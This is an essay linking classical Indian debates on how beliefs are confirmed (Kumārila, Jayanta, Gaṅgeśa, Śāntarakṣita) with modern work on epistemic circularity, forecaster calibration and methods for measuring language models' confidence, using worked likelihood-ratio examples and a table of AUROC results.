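Nyāya gave the most detailed account of how people check a cognition. It begins with apperception (anuvyavasāya), a second cognition whose object is the first. A person who sees a jar is aware only of the jar. The person becomes aware of having seen it through apperception, and can then ask whether the seeing was genuine.

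The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) describes two main ways to answer: identifying the source and inferring from success. Identifying the source means looking for signs of a good one, called merits (guṇa), and signs of a bad one, called flaws (doṣa). With testimony, the main merit is that the speaker knows the truth and wants to pass it on without deceiving anyone. With inference, a fallacy is a flaw. The remark "You can't really see John from this distance" points to a flaw in an apparent perception. Inference from success works backwards from the result: "I would not be drinking now if what I had seen were not water, and I am drinking."

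Drinking is good evidence that there was water, but weaker evidence that the person had really seen it. A traveller might walk towards a mirage and find a hidden spring. The belief would be true and the action would succeed, but the cognition would not have come from a genuine source. Since Nyāya requires knowledge to be both true and correctly produced, a careful person would also need to check the source.

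Checking a belief by examining its source exposes Nyāya to the regress. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, the Mīmāṃsā objector says that if a person needs another cognition to learn about the merits of a source, that cognition will need a good source too. Śāntarakṣita replied that people learn about the merits of a source from success, which needs no further support. Examining sources therefore depends on the special status of success and is open to the same problem about dreams.

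Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary on Nyāya's founding text in about the fourth century, had answered an earlier form of the regress objection without giving success a special status. The sceptical Buddhist Nāgārjuna had argued that anyone who needs a source of knowledge to know something also needs another source to confirm that one, and so on without end. In a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology, Vātsyāyana replied that people do identify their sources, with thoughts such as "My knowledge is perceptual" or "My knowledge is testimonial", and then pursue wealth, pleasure, righteousness or liberation. If each such thought first required an endless series of others, nobody would act on one. People therefore confirm some of their claims without first confirming whatever confirms them.

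Vātsyāyana's argument refutes the claim that checking must always lead to further checking. A sceptic could still say that people stop checking too early, and he can answer only that life would be impossible otherwise, which Mīmāṃsā also argued. Both schools accept some cognition by default until something overrides it, but Kumārila does this with the first cognition and Vātsyāyana with the one that checks it.

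### Acting before confirmation

If confirmation comes from action, people have to act before they have it. An opponent in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* argues that this is circular, because a sane person acts only on conviction, and on the Buddhist view conviction comes only from acting. Śāntarakṣita replies in his verses that people may act on a doubtful cognition without being irrational, because they have no other way to reach the result.

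Uddyotakara, a Nyāya philosopher who wrote before Kumārila, had proposed a different solution. He was asked whether valid cognition or successful action comes first, and answered that the question does not arise because the cycle of rebirth has no beginning. Even a newborn has cognitions of kinds it already tested in earlier lives. Shida points out that this cannot explain mistakes. A person with infinitely many past lives would also have picked up shells expecting silver, so the next glint should leave that person unsure.

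Later Nyāya authors agreed with Śāntarakṣita that people can act while in doubt. Vācaspati gave the example of farmers, who sow without being certain of a harvest because drought may ruin it. But if people can act without confirmation, it is not obvious what confirmation is for. Shah recounts that a Mīmāṃsā speaker in Jayanta's work raises this objection. The speaker's opponent describes a farmer who sows a few rice seeds in an earthen bowl, finds them fit, and only then sows a field. The speaker replies that the two sowings are in exactly the same position as far as confirmation is concerned.

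This reply overlooks why the farmer tests seeds in a bowl. The trial risks only a few seeds and gives evidence about the rest. Confirmation can be very useful to someone who still has a decision to make, even if a person who has just drunk a cup of water may gain little by confirming that it was water.

Jayanta himself defended later confirmation on similar grounds. He conceded that in everyday matters it is almost pointless for the belief in question, but he thought it valuable because it shows people which kinds of source to trust. Patients can check medical treatises by seeing whether the treatments work, and so learn that statements by reliable people are true. They can then apply this lesson to the Vedas, whose promises of heaven nobody can test. Vedic rituals are expensive and laborious, so Jayanta thought a wise person would establish the text's reliability before performing one.

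His position is attractive because it requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The inference from success in medicine to claims about heaven is much weaker. A physician's record with fevers is evidence about other treatments but hardly about life after death, and no result could correct a mistake about that. Shah thinks that the argument has a theological motive and that testimony should ultimately be tested in practice like everything else.

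### Jayanta's argument that every cognition starts in doubt

Jayanta argued that a new cognition reveals its object but not its own validity. When someone perceives something blue, the only feature of the perception they can detect at that moment is that it is a cognition, and false cognitions have that feature too. He compared this to seeing a tall upright shape in the distance, which could be a person or a post, since both are upright. He concluded that every cognition is doubtful when it arises.

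Jayanta admitted that people do not usually feel any such doubt, but he said that one can infer it from the presence of all its causes. According to Shida, he also said that by "doubt" he meant only that the person has not yet grasped the cognition's validity. This makes his claim much more plausible and less opposed to Kumārila, since a person can fail to grasp that a belief is valid and still have no reason to question it.

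By contrast, he said that the experience of success needs no testing, because nobody who is having it feels any doubt. This is hard to reconcile with his view of ordinary perceptions, where he gave no weight to the absence of felt doubt. He could appeal to his claim that success never occurs with illusory objects, but dreams cast doubt on that claim.

As a further defence, Jayanta suggested examining the causes of the experience of success, and quoted Kumārila's own rule that one should not doubt a cognition when a thorough search has found no defect. His opponent asked why one should not examine the original cognition in the same way. In Shah's account, Jayanta answered that such an examination would still not make the cognition valid automatically, and that people in any case act first and then see what happens. Shah concludes that Jayanta has shown that no cognition has a right to count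 as valid without a test. This is too generous, because Jayanta exempts the experience of success from testing. He does establish that people can act without first regarding a cognition as valid.

The other branch of Mīmāṃsā, which followed Kumārila's junior contemporary Prabhākara, took the more extreme view that no cognition is false. On this view, someone who mistakes a shell for silver perceives something shiny and remembers silver, but fails to notice that the perception and the memory are separate. Neither is false. The same explanation covers dreams, which are memories that the dreamer does not recognise as memories. If no cognition is false, none needs checking, including those that the Vedas produce.

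*Indian Logic Part 02* sets out two objections that Jayanta made to the Prabhākara view. First, someone who mistakes another thing for silver is aware of a single perception of silver, not of a perception together with a memory. Second, Prabhākara's followers held that every cognition reveals itself, so they could hardly say that a memory goes unrecognised. Their view also leaves the practical problem unsolved, because a buyer who has confused a perception with a memory still needs some way to find out before paying for the silver.

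### Gaṅgeśa's argument from doubt

In the fourteenth century Gaṅgeśa, the most influential of the later Nyāya philosophers, used the possibility of doubt to argue against intrinsic validity. By then there were three main accounts of how people know, without outside help, that a cognition is valid. Prabhākara's followers said that the cognition reveals its own validity. Kumārila's followers said that seeing a jar gives the jar the new feature of being cognized, from which a person infers both the seeing and its validity. According to *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4*, Murāri Miśra said that apperception reveals the cognition and its validity together. Gaṅgeśa defined intrinsic validity in a way that covered all three accounts.

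His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Suppose that whoever has a genuine perception thereby knows that it is genuine.
2. Nobody can doubt what they already know to be so.
3. It follows that nobody could doubt a genuine perception.
4. But people sometimes do, as when a traveller really sees water and wonders whether it is a mirage.

The supposition must therefore be false, and knowing that one knows takes a separate act.

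A Mīmāṃsaka could reply in two ways. The first is that the traveller who wonders never had a definite cognition of water, so there was no validity to know about. This works for a hazy glimpse, but less well for someone who is sure of the water and starts to wonder a minute later. The second is that the traveller did know the perception was valid, but lost that knowledge when the doubt arose. This fits Kumārila's view that validity can disappear and return. But he also said that people should not doubt without specific grounds, so he would have to treat much of this doubt as unreasonable while accepting that it occurs.

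The argument is strongest against the claim that people always know that they know. It does not refute the claim that they are entitled to a belief until something counts against it, because a person may be entitled to a belief and still doubt it. On Keating's reading, Pārthasārathi also required a separate check before people can know that they know, so a follower of Kumārila could accept Gaṅgeśa's conclusion.

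According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaṅgeśa admitted that some perceptions practically certify themselves, such as seeing a small āmalaka fruit in the palm of one's hand. He also thought that people know certain matters by apperception without any possibility of error. He objected that Mīmāṃsā turned such cases into a general rule.

He also did not think that knowledge requires removing every possible doubt. Even hundreds of observations cannot guarantee a generalisation. He gave the example of the belief that iron can scratch anything made of earth, which diamonds had shown to be false. But someone who lights a fire whenever they want smoke cannot seriously claim to doubt that fire produces smoke. When people check a cognition, he allowed them to trust the check unless something defeats it, which applies Kumārila's rule to the check instead of the original cognition.

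### What the two sides share

By this point the schools mostly agree on what a sensible person would do. Both sides let people take a clear perception at face value and expect them to give it up when they find a contradiction or a fault in its source. Even the Buddhists' familiar perceptions and Gaṅgeśa's fruit work much as Kumārila said all cognitions do.

They also agree that confirmation does not make a perception true. Śāntarakṣita says in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* that confirmation makes people certain of a validity that is already there and does not produce a new one. In an unfamiliar case, as Jha translates him, validity may be present although nobody can yet ascertain it. No party to the dispute thought that carrying water could turn a false perception of a jar into a true one.

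They still differ over the believer's position. For Kumārila, carrying water in the jar does not make a person more entitled to believe it is there, because the belief already had all the standing it needed. For Śāntarakṣita, the person gains a certainty they lacked. For Nyāya, the person already knew that there was a jar and now also knows that they know it. In the last two accounts, confirmation gives the belief a standing it lacked without changing whether it is true.

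Kumārila's position is harder to accept here because he treats the possible results of a trial unequally. The belief loses its validity if the jar cannot carry water, but gains nothing if the jar can. It is odd that passing the trial adds no support, since a person who tries the jar without knowing the result in advance risks finding that the belief fails.

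## What a check can add to a belief

If support for a belief means the probability that it is true, Kumārila cannot be right that failing a trial counts against a belief while passing adds nothing. A person's probability before a trial must equal the average of the probabilities they would have after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would lower the probability, a pass must raise it. Kumārila could answer that validity does not come in degrees, so it is not a probability. This keeps his theory consistent, but someone deciding whether to rely on a belief still needs to know how much a pass raises the probability that it is true.

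### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 similar questions and gets 600 right (all the figures in this example are invented). The model then checks its own answers, accepting 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 570 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has about a 70% chance of being right, compared with 60% before the check. If an outside test of the same 1,000 answers accepts 95% of the right ones but only 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 570 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which raises the chance to about 97%.

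The calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds here start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. A check multiplies the first number by its pass rate on right answers and the second by its pass rate on wrong answers, so:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate on right answers ÷ pass rate on wrong answers)

Statisticians call the quantity in brackets the likelihood ratio. It is about 1.6 for the lenient self-check and 19 for the outside test. A check that passes every answer has a ratio of 1, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Tossing a coin for each answer also has a ratio of 1, even though it rejects half of them. The same rule applies to a failure, with failure rates in place of pass rates.

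| Check | Ratio for a pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Ratio for a failure | Chance of being right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1 | 60% | – | – |
| Lenient self-check | 1.6 | 70% | 0.125 | 16% |
| Outside test | 19 | 97% | 0.053 | 7% |

The last two checks pass the same share of right answers and differ only in how many wrong answers they reject. A developer who tried them only on right answers would therefore see no difference between them.

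Failing the lenient check divides the odds by eight, while passing it multiplies them by only 1.6. Kumārila is therefore roughly right to treat the two results unequally when nearly everything passes the trial. He is wrong to do so for a demanding trial such as carrying water, because few things that merely look like jars would pass it.

### Repeated checks and shared error

Since one lenient pass adds little, a user might ask for three. The gain depends on whether the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong answer that has passed one check is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the next, and likewise for right answers. If they are independent, the user can multiply the odds by the ratio three times, and three passes raise the chance that the answer is right from 60% to about 86%. If the second and third checks repeat the first, the same 570 right answers and 240 wrong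 ones pass every time, and the chance stays at 70%.

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose that half of the wrong answers contain a kind of mistake that the checker never detects, and that it passes 20% of the rest. It still passes 60% of wrong answers overall, so a single pass is as strong evidence as before. But after three rounds, about 202 wrong answers remain, nearly all with the undetected kind of mistake, along with 514 right ones if the checker's errors on right answers are independent. An answer that has passed all three rounds therefore has only about a 72% chance of being right. Further rounds would lower that chance, because each would reject a few more right answers and almost no wrong ones.

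The same reasoning applies to the jeweller, the chemist and the bank who all accept a piece of silver. Their agreement adds a great deal of support if a fake that fools the jeweller's eye would still fail the chemist's acid test, but very little if the chemist and the bank only read the jeweller's certificate. Kumārila's view that agreement adds nothing fits only the second case.

Whether a check is inside or outside the model matters only because it affects which errors the check shares with the answer. A model that adds up a column of figures again by a different method may catch most of its own slips. An outside reference book will confirm a model's mistake if it contains the same mistake as the training text. A software test that only checks whether a program starts is also outside the model, but almost every wrong program passes it. Outside checks are often better because they tend to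 go wrong for different reasons than the model does, but someone has to find out whether this is true of a particular check.

### Proving a source reliable by its own reports

To measure a check's pass rates, somebody needs a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. If the only way to learn which are right is to rely on the source under examination, the argument becomes circular. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) examines this problem for sense perception. Alston calls perception reliable if it tends to give true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter. The obvious evidence would be a long list of perceptual beliefs, of which, say, 97% turned out to be true. But somebody has to look to learn whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second observer would also be using perception, and so would anyone who examined a photograph. Successful predictions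 do not help either, since people have to observe that the predictions came true.

Anyone who accepts the premises of this argument is already relying on perception in practice. Alston named this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary logical circularity because the claim that perception is reliable is not among the premises.

Alston concluded that a track record can support the general claim that perception is reliable, provided that people have justification for a perceptual belief whenever it rests on how things appear to them and nothing overrides it. They can then accept each item in the record without first having justification for trusting perception in general. The condition is very close to Kumārila's rule, and Alston defended it with a similar regress argument. The track-record argument still cannot convince anyone who truly doubts perception, because that person will reject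 its premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later book in which Alston conceded that crystal-ball gazing, if reliable, could also be shown to be reliable by its own record. The argument therefore cannot help anyone choose between perception and crystal-ball gazing.

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave an example that makes the problem harder to accept. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no other evidence that it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. In Barnett's version (*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, 2013), she does this for ten days and then infers from the flawless record that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism,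 the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because on that theory every step of Roxanne's reasoning is legitimate. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable, and Kumārila's is such a theory.

The likelihood ratio explains what is wrong with Roxanne's record. She would have counted ten matches out of ten whether the gauge was good or bad, provided that a bad gauge showed no suspicious pattern, so her procedure has a ratio of 1. Titelbaum reaches a similar verdict without probabilities in *Tell Me You Love Me*. He argues that an investigation cannot support a claim if the investigator knows beforehand that it could not count against the claim. In one of his examples, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester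 to tell true stories of his conquests if he is, and to invent convincing ones if he is not. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so they should not persuade him even if they are true.

This leaves open whether Roxanne may believe a single reading. Barnett thinks she may not, and that her mistake came on the first day, when she trusted a source she had no reason to think reliable. Barnett says the same of Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes it.

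Raymond could learn a little from this answer if he treated it as evidence instead of taking the islander's word. If the three kinds are equally common, a "yes" raises the chance that the islander is a knight from 33% to 40%, since half of the fools would have said "no". Raymond would learn much more by asking a question whose answer he already knows, such as whether two and two make four, than by asking the islander to vouch for himself. A "yes" would then raise the chance to 67%, because no knave would give it.

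Philosophers disagree about how to avoid bootstrapping without giving up ordinary knowledge. If people must establish that a source is reliable before they use it, they need another source to do so, and the regress returns. As Titelbaum reports, James Van Cleve argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. The other main replies each have a cost:

- Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that common sense tells people directly that their faculties are reliable. But common sense is itself one of the faculties in question.
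- Crispin Wright holds that people may take the reliability of perception for granted without evidence, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes trust practical without giving any reason to think that perception is reliable.
- Some philosophers say that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Roxanne fails this condition, since she would have trusted a bad gauge too. Unfortunately, some ordinary knowledge from induction also fails it.
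- Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue against banning this type of reasoning altogether and propose modest restrictions that would stop cases like Roxanne's.

Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on the source itself. The choice between circularity and scepticism is difficult for such sources, and perception and memory are plausible examples. A fuel gauge is not basic, because Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, and its reading would differ from a bad gauge's. For most factual questions, a language model is not basic for its users either, so they can demand outside evidence of its reliability without doubting everything else they believe.

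### Whether forecasters can certify their own calibration

The rule for odds requires a starting figure, the chance that an answer is right before any check. A model can supply this figure by stating its confidence, but the figure is useful only if it is calibrated. For example, about 60% of the answers the model gives with 60% confidence should be right. Statisticians have proved several theorems about whether forecasters can guarantee their own calibration. Their usual example is someone forecasting the chance of rain the next day.

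In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all his probabilities, including those he would hold after any possible weather, fit together according to the laws of probability. Days are then selected by any rule that uses only what he knows when he makes the forecast, such as all the days on which he gives about a 30% chance of rain. Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain (assign probability 1) that the difference between his average forecast on the selected days and the proportion of them on which it rains will shrink to zero as those days accumulate.

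A coherent forecaster always expects the difference between the outcome and the forecast to average zero, whatever has happened so far. He is therefore certain that the differences will even out over time, like winnings in a fair game. But he can still be wrong about the weather. In a comment published with the article, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within a week.

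Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for the idea that rational people need only be coherent. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%. It seems sensible for him to say 20% next time. But he already knew this record when he arrived at his latest 30%, so he cannot coherently treat it as a new reason to change. He has to dismiss the possibility that he is miscalibrated "however strong the evidence against him might be". Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program, which its users modify or discard when its predictions fail. A language model is a system of this kind, so its users can correct its confidence without being incoherent themselves.

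Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. In the proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecaster gives a probability x of at most one half, the true chance of rain is x + ½, and if x is greater than one half, the true chance is 1 − x. Rain then follows 80% of the forecasts of 30%, and 30% of the forecasts of 70%. This does not contradict Dawid's theorem, because a coherent forecaster is certain that such a mismatch will not persist. The proof shows only that each forecaster would be miscalibrated in some possible weather, which need not be ordinary weather.

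A forecaster cannot escape this just by giving up coherence. According to Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), any forecaster who does not randomise can be defeated by some sequence of outcomes. An opponent who controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts would always be badly wrong.

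Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can escape. The opponent may know the method and all the past forecasts, but must settle the next day's weather without seeing the next random draw. The forecaster also has to learn each outcome. With these assumptions, the stated probabilities come as close as one likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the sequence. In their survey Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a proof that goes roughly as follows:

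1. Treat the forecasts as a game in which the forecaster loses points for being miscalibrated.
2. Suppose that the opponent has to announce the probabilities they will use to pick the weather. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted figure, and stay nearly calibrated.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a forecaster who may randomise can do equally well on average without the announcement.

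The randomness can be very slight. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method that chooses at random between two almost identical forecasts, so only the last digit is hidden.

The method needs no knowledge of meteorology, so a calibrated record is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the weather. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

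Stricter tests do not solve the problem if the forecaster knows what they are. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, someone who knows nothing about the weather can also get at least a 95% chance by randomising their forecasts. A pass could then have a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of knowledge. The survey also describes a better test, which compares forecasters by checking whether each is calibrated on the days picked out by another's forecasts. An ignorant forecaster cannot count on passing it.

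Dawid's theorem and Foster and Vohra's both assume that the forecaster keeps learning the outcomes. A language model often answers a series of questions without finding out whether its earlier answers were right. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the case of a coherent person who gets no such feedback. For a set of events whose order makes no difference, this person expects to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

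Independence is a demanding condition. Dawid discusses an argument by J. M. Harrison about questions as unrelated as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. If the same person estimates both, a general tendency to overconfidence would affect both answers, so anyone who suspects this tendency in themselves cannot treat the two answers as independent. Shared error therefore limits what forecasters can promise about their own calibration, just as it limits what repeated checks can add.

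### Whether a known error rate counts against a single answer

Suppose a user asks a model about an obscure historical figure and knows that 40% of the model's answers to such questions are wrong. Nothing contradicts this answer, so on Kumārila's theory it stays valid unless knowing the error rate counts as being aware of a fault in the answer's cause.

Umbeka would probably have said that it does not, since he replied that errors elsewhere are no reason to doubt a definite cognition. But in the passage McCrea translates, Umbeka's objector had argued only that a defect nobody has noticed now may be discovered later or under other conditions.

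A statistician would reply that the user has more evidence than the objector did. The mere possibility of a hidden defect applies equally to every cognition, so it gives no reason to trust one less than another. The 40% error rate applies to answers of one kind, and if the user knows nothing that sets this answer apart from the others, the chance that it is wrong is 40%.

Other parts of the Mīmāṃsā theory support the statistician. Commenting on verse 53, Umbeka said that people can infer faults from their effects, so one could infer a fault from a long run of wrong answers. A follower of Kumārila also cannot ignore the tally of errors, because the belief that 40% of the answers were wrong is itself a definite cognition and stands until something overrides it.

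Umbeka could object that a process can be faulty even when the cause of this particular answer is not. Learning the rate is like learning that 40% of the patients on a ward have an eye disease that makes shells look yellow, without learning which patients have it. The distinction is real, but a patient on that ward would still have good reason to hesitate before insisting that a shell is yellow.

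A more serious difficulty is that any answer belongs to many kinds at once. Alston notes that a belief about a nearby tree is also a belief about a tree and a belief about the immediate surroundings, and that each kind may be reliable to a different degree. An error rate of 40% for obscure people might combine a rate of 5% for those with an encyclopedia entry and 70% for the rest. A user who learns which group this person belongs to should therefore use that group's rate instead. Until then, the general rate is the best available, and the possibility of a better one is no reason to assume that the answer is right.

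Umbeka's advice is sound where errors are very rare, as they are when people look at ordinary objects in good light. If any error rate above zero were enough to defeat a belief, every belief would be defeated. But his argument applies equally to error rates of one in ten thousand and four in ten, and Kumārila's division of cognitions into valid and invalid has no degrees to reflect the difference. The statistical view accounts for both rates, because the error rate determines how confident the user should be before any check.

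Once the user knows that errors are common, the model's assurance that it is sure does not restore the original trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a reason to think a source unreliable counts against everything the source reports, including reports about its own reliability. The user can still treat the assurance as a lenient check with known pass rates, which would raise the chance that the answer is right from 60% to 70%. An outside test could raise it to 97%, but if 90% of the model's answers to such questions were wrong, an answer that passed the same test would still have almost a one in three chance of being wrong.

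## What a model's confidence is and how well it tracks the truth

A language model can estimate how likely an answer is to be right, but no single number inside it is its confidence. Researchers obtain these estimates in at least five ways, which can give very different results for the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced two of these methods in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and tested them on models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters.

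### Five kinds of confidence

| Kind | How researchers obtain it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | Access to the model's probabilities |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True" | The same access, and a second run |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Have the model forecast from the question alone whether it will answer correctly | In the original version, extra training on graded answers |
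| Stated percentage | Ask the model to write down a number | Only the model's text |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match | Several runs |

Token probability tends to favour short answers. Suppose a model choosing between Auckland and Wellington as the capital of New Zealand gives "Auckland", a single token, a probability of 0.3, and gives the two tokens of "Wellington" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. Rescaling 0.3 and 0.2 to add up to one makes Auckland the answer, with 60% confidence. Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which for Wellington is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. Wellington then becomes the answer, also with 60% confidence.

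Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each option a letter, so every answer was a single token, such as "B". Their largest models' probabilities then closely matched their success rates on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, although further training as an assistant made the match worse. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration. A model can do well on ordinary multiple choice by comparing the options, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is right.

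P(True) is a self-check that gives the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. The model first answers a question freely, then sees the question again with its answer and has to choose between "True" and "False". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples mostly improved its calibration and did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before it judged one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short.

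For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. The target for each question was the fraction of answers that were right, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this fraction from the question alone. The target measures how often the model answers correctly, which it can do without knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number (one with smaller factors) will be right about three times in four if it picks at random from 1 to 100. Its right answers are lucky, like those of the traveller who walks towards a mirage and happens to find a spring.

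A stated percentage is the easiest kind of confidence to obtain, and often the only one available, because many companies do not show users their models' token probabilities. The model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may partly reflect how people usually write about being sure. Agreement among repeated answers to the same question also requires only text. It roughly estimates the total probability the model gives to an answer across all its wordings, which corrects one defect of token probability. But agreement will also be high when the model gives most of its probability to a false answer.

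### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets five right and states its confidence in each answer as follows (these figures are invented too):

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

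Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (p − y)²

The four answers at 0.9 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84. Those at 0.7 contribute 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16, and those at 0.2 contribute 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The total is 2.08, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.208. Lower is better, and forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

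calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

The bins are the three rows of the table. At a confidence of 0.9, the model is right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The gaps in the other two rows are both 0.2, so the error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.18. The result depends on how the answers are binned, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out.

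AUROC measures ranking power. It takes every pair made of one right and one wrong answer and asks how often the right one has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer ahead + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in 7. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 19.5 ÷ 25 = 0.78.

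Now suppose that the model had said 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 instead of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, or had said 0.5 every time:

| Score | As first stated | Inflated | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.208 | 0.441 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | 0.18 | 0.456 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.5 |

The inflated figures rank the answers in the same order but are badly calibrated. If a model is right half the time and always reports 0.5, its confidence is well calibrated but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalises both faults but doesn't show which one caused a bad score.

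Anyone with a sample of graded answers can correct the inflated figures by replacing each with the success rate observed at that level, so that 0.99 becomes 0.75. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did something similar with a model they had trained to predict whether other models' answers were right. Its calibration error on a new set of trivia questions was 0.105. Adjusting its figures using 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031 and left AUROC at 0.896. The correction needs grades from outside the model, so the calibrated confidence depends on earlier checks, as the coin expert's eye does in Kamalaśīla's example.

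Poor ranking is harder to repair, because an adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order cannot improve it. Ranking also determines how useful confidence is as a check. If a user accepts only the answers at 0.9, three of the five right answers and one of the five wrong ones pass, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the user also accepts those at 0.7, all five right answers and three of the wrong ones pass, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. The inflated figures give the same ratios at higher cut-offs.

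### P(True) against plain likelihood

P(True) requires an extra run of the model, so it should do better than figures the model has already produced. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared it with two versions of token probability: the total likelihood of the answer and the average per token, as in the Auckland example. Phalod tested five open models with between about 1 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a common misconception. Phalod used the per-token score to choose each answer, then had the same model judge whether it was right.

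The table gives AUROC for each model:

| Model | ARC: per token | ARC: P(True) | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: per token | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
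| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

Qwen-7B's rise from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge is impressive, but its starting score was barely better than chance. Total likelihood reached 0.753 without a second run. On TruthfulQA, total likelihood ranked answers better than P(True) for all five models, although the comparison is not exact because the two methods sometimes selected different answers. TinyLlama's 0.363 on TruthfulQA is below chance because the model tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones.

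Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning in its own work but still miss a false statement that is fluently worded. This fits the difference between the two sets of questions, but the sets also differ in other ways. A misconception learned in training would affect both the model's answer and its judgment of that answer.

The DeepSeek model's results are weaker evidence about P(True) than they seem. Its developers trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, but Phalod's method did not let it do so. It got only 28% of the ARC questions right, about the same as guessing.

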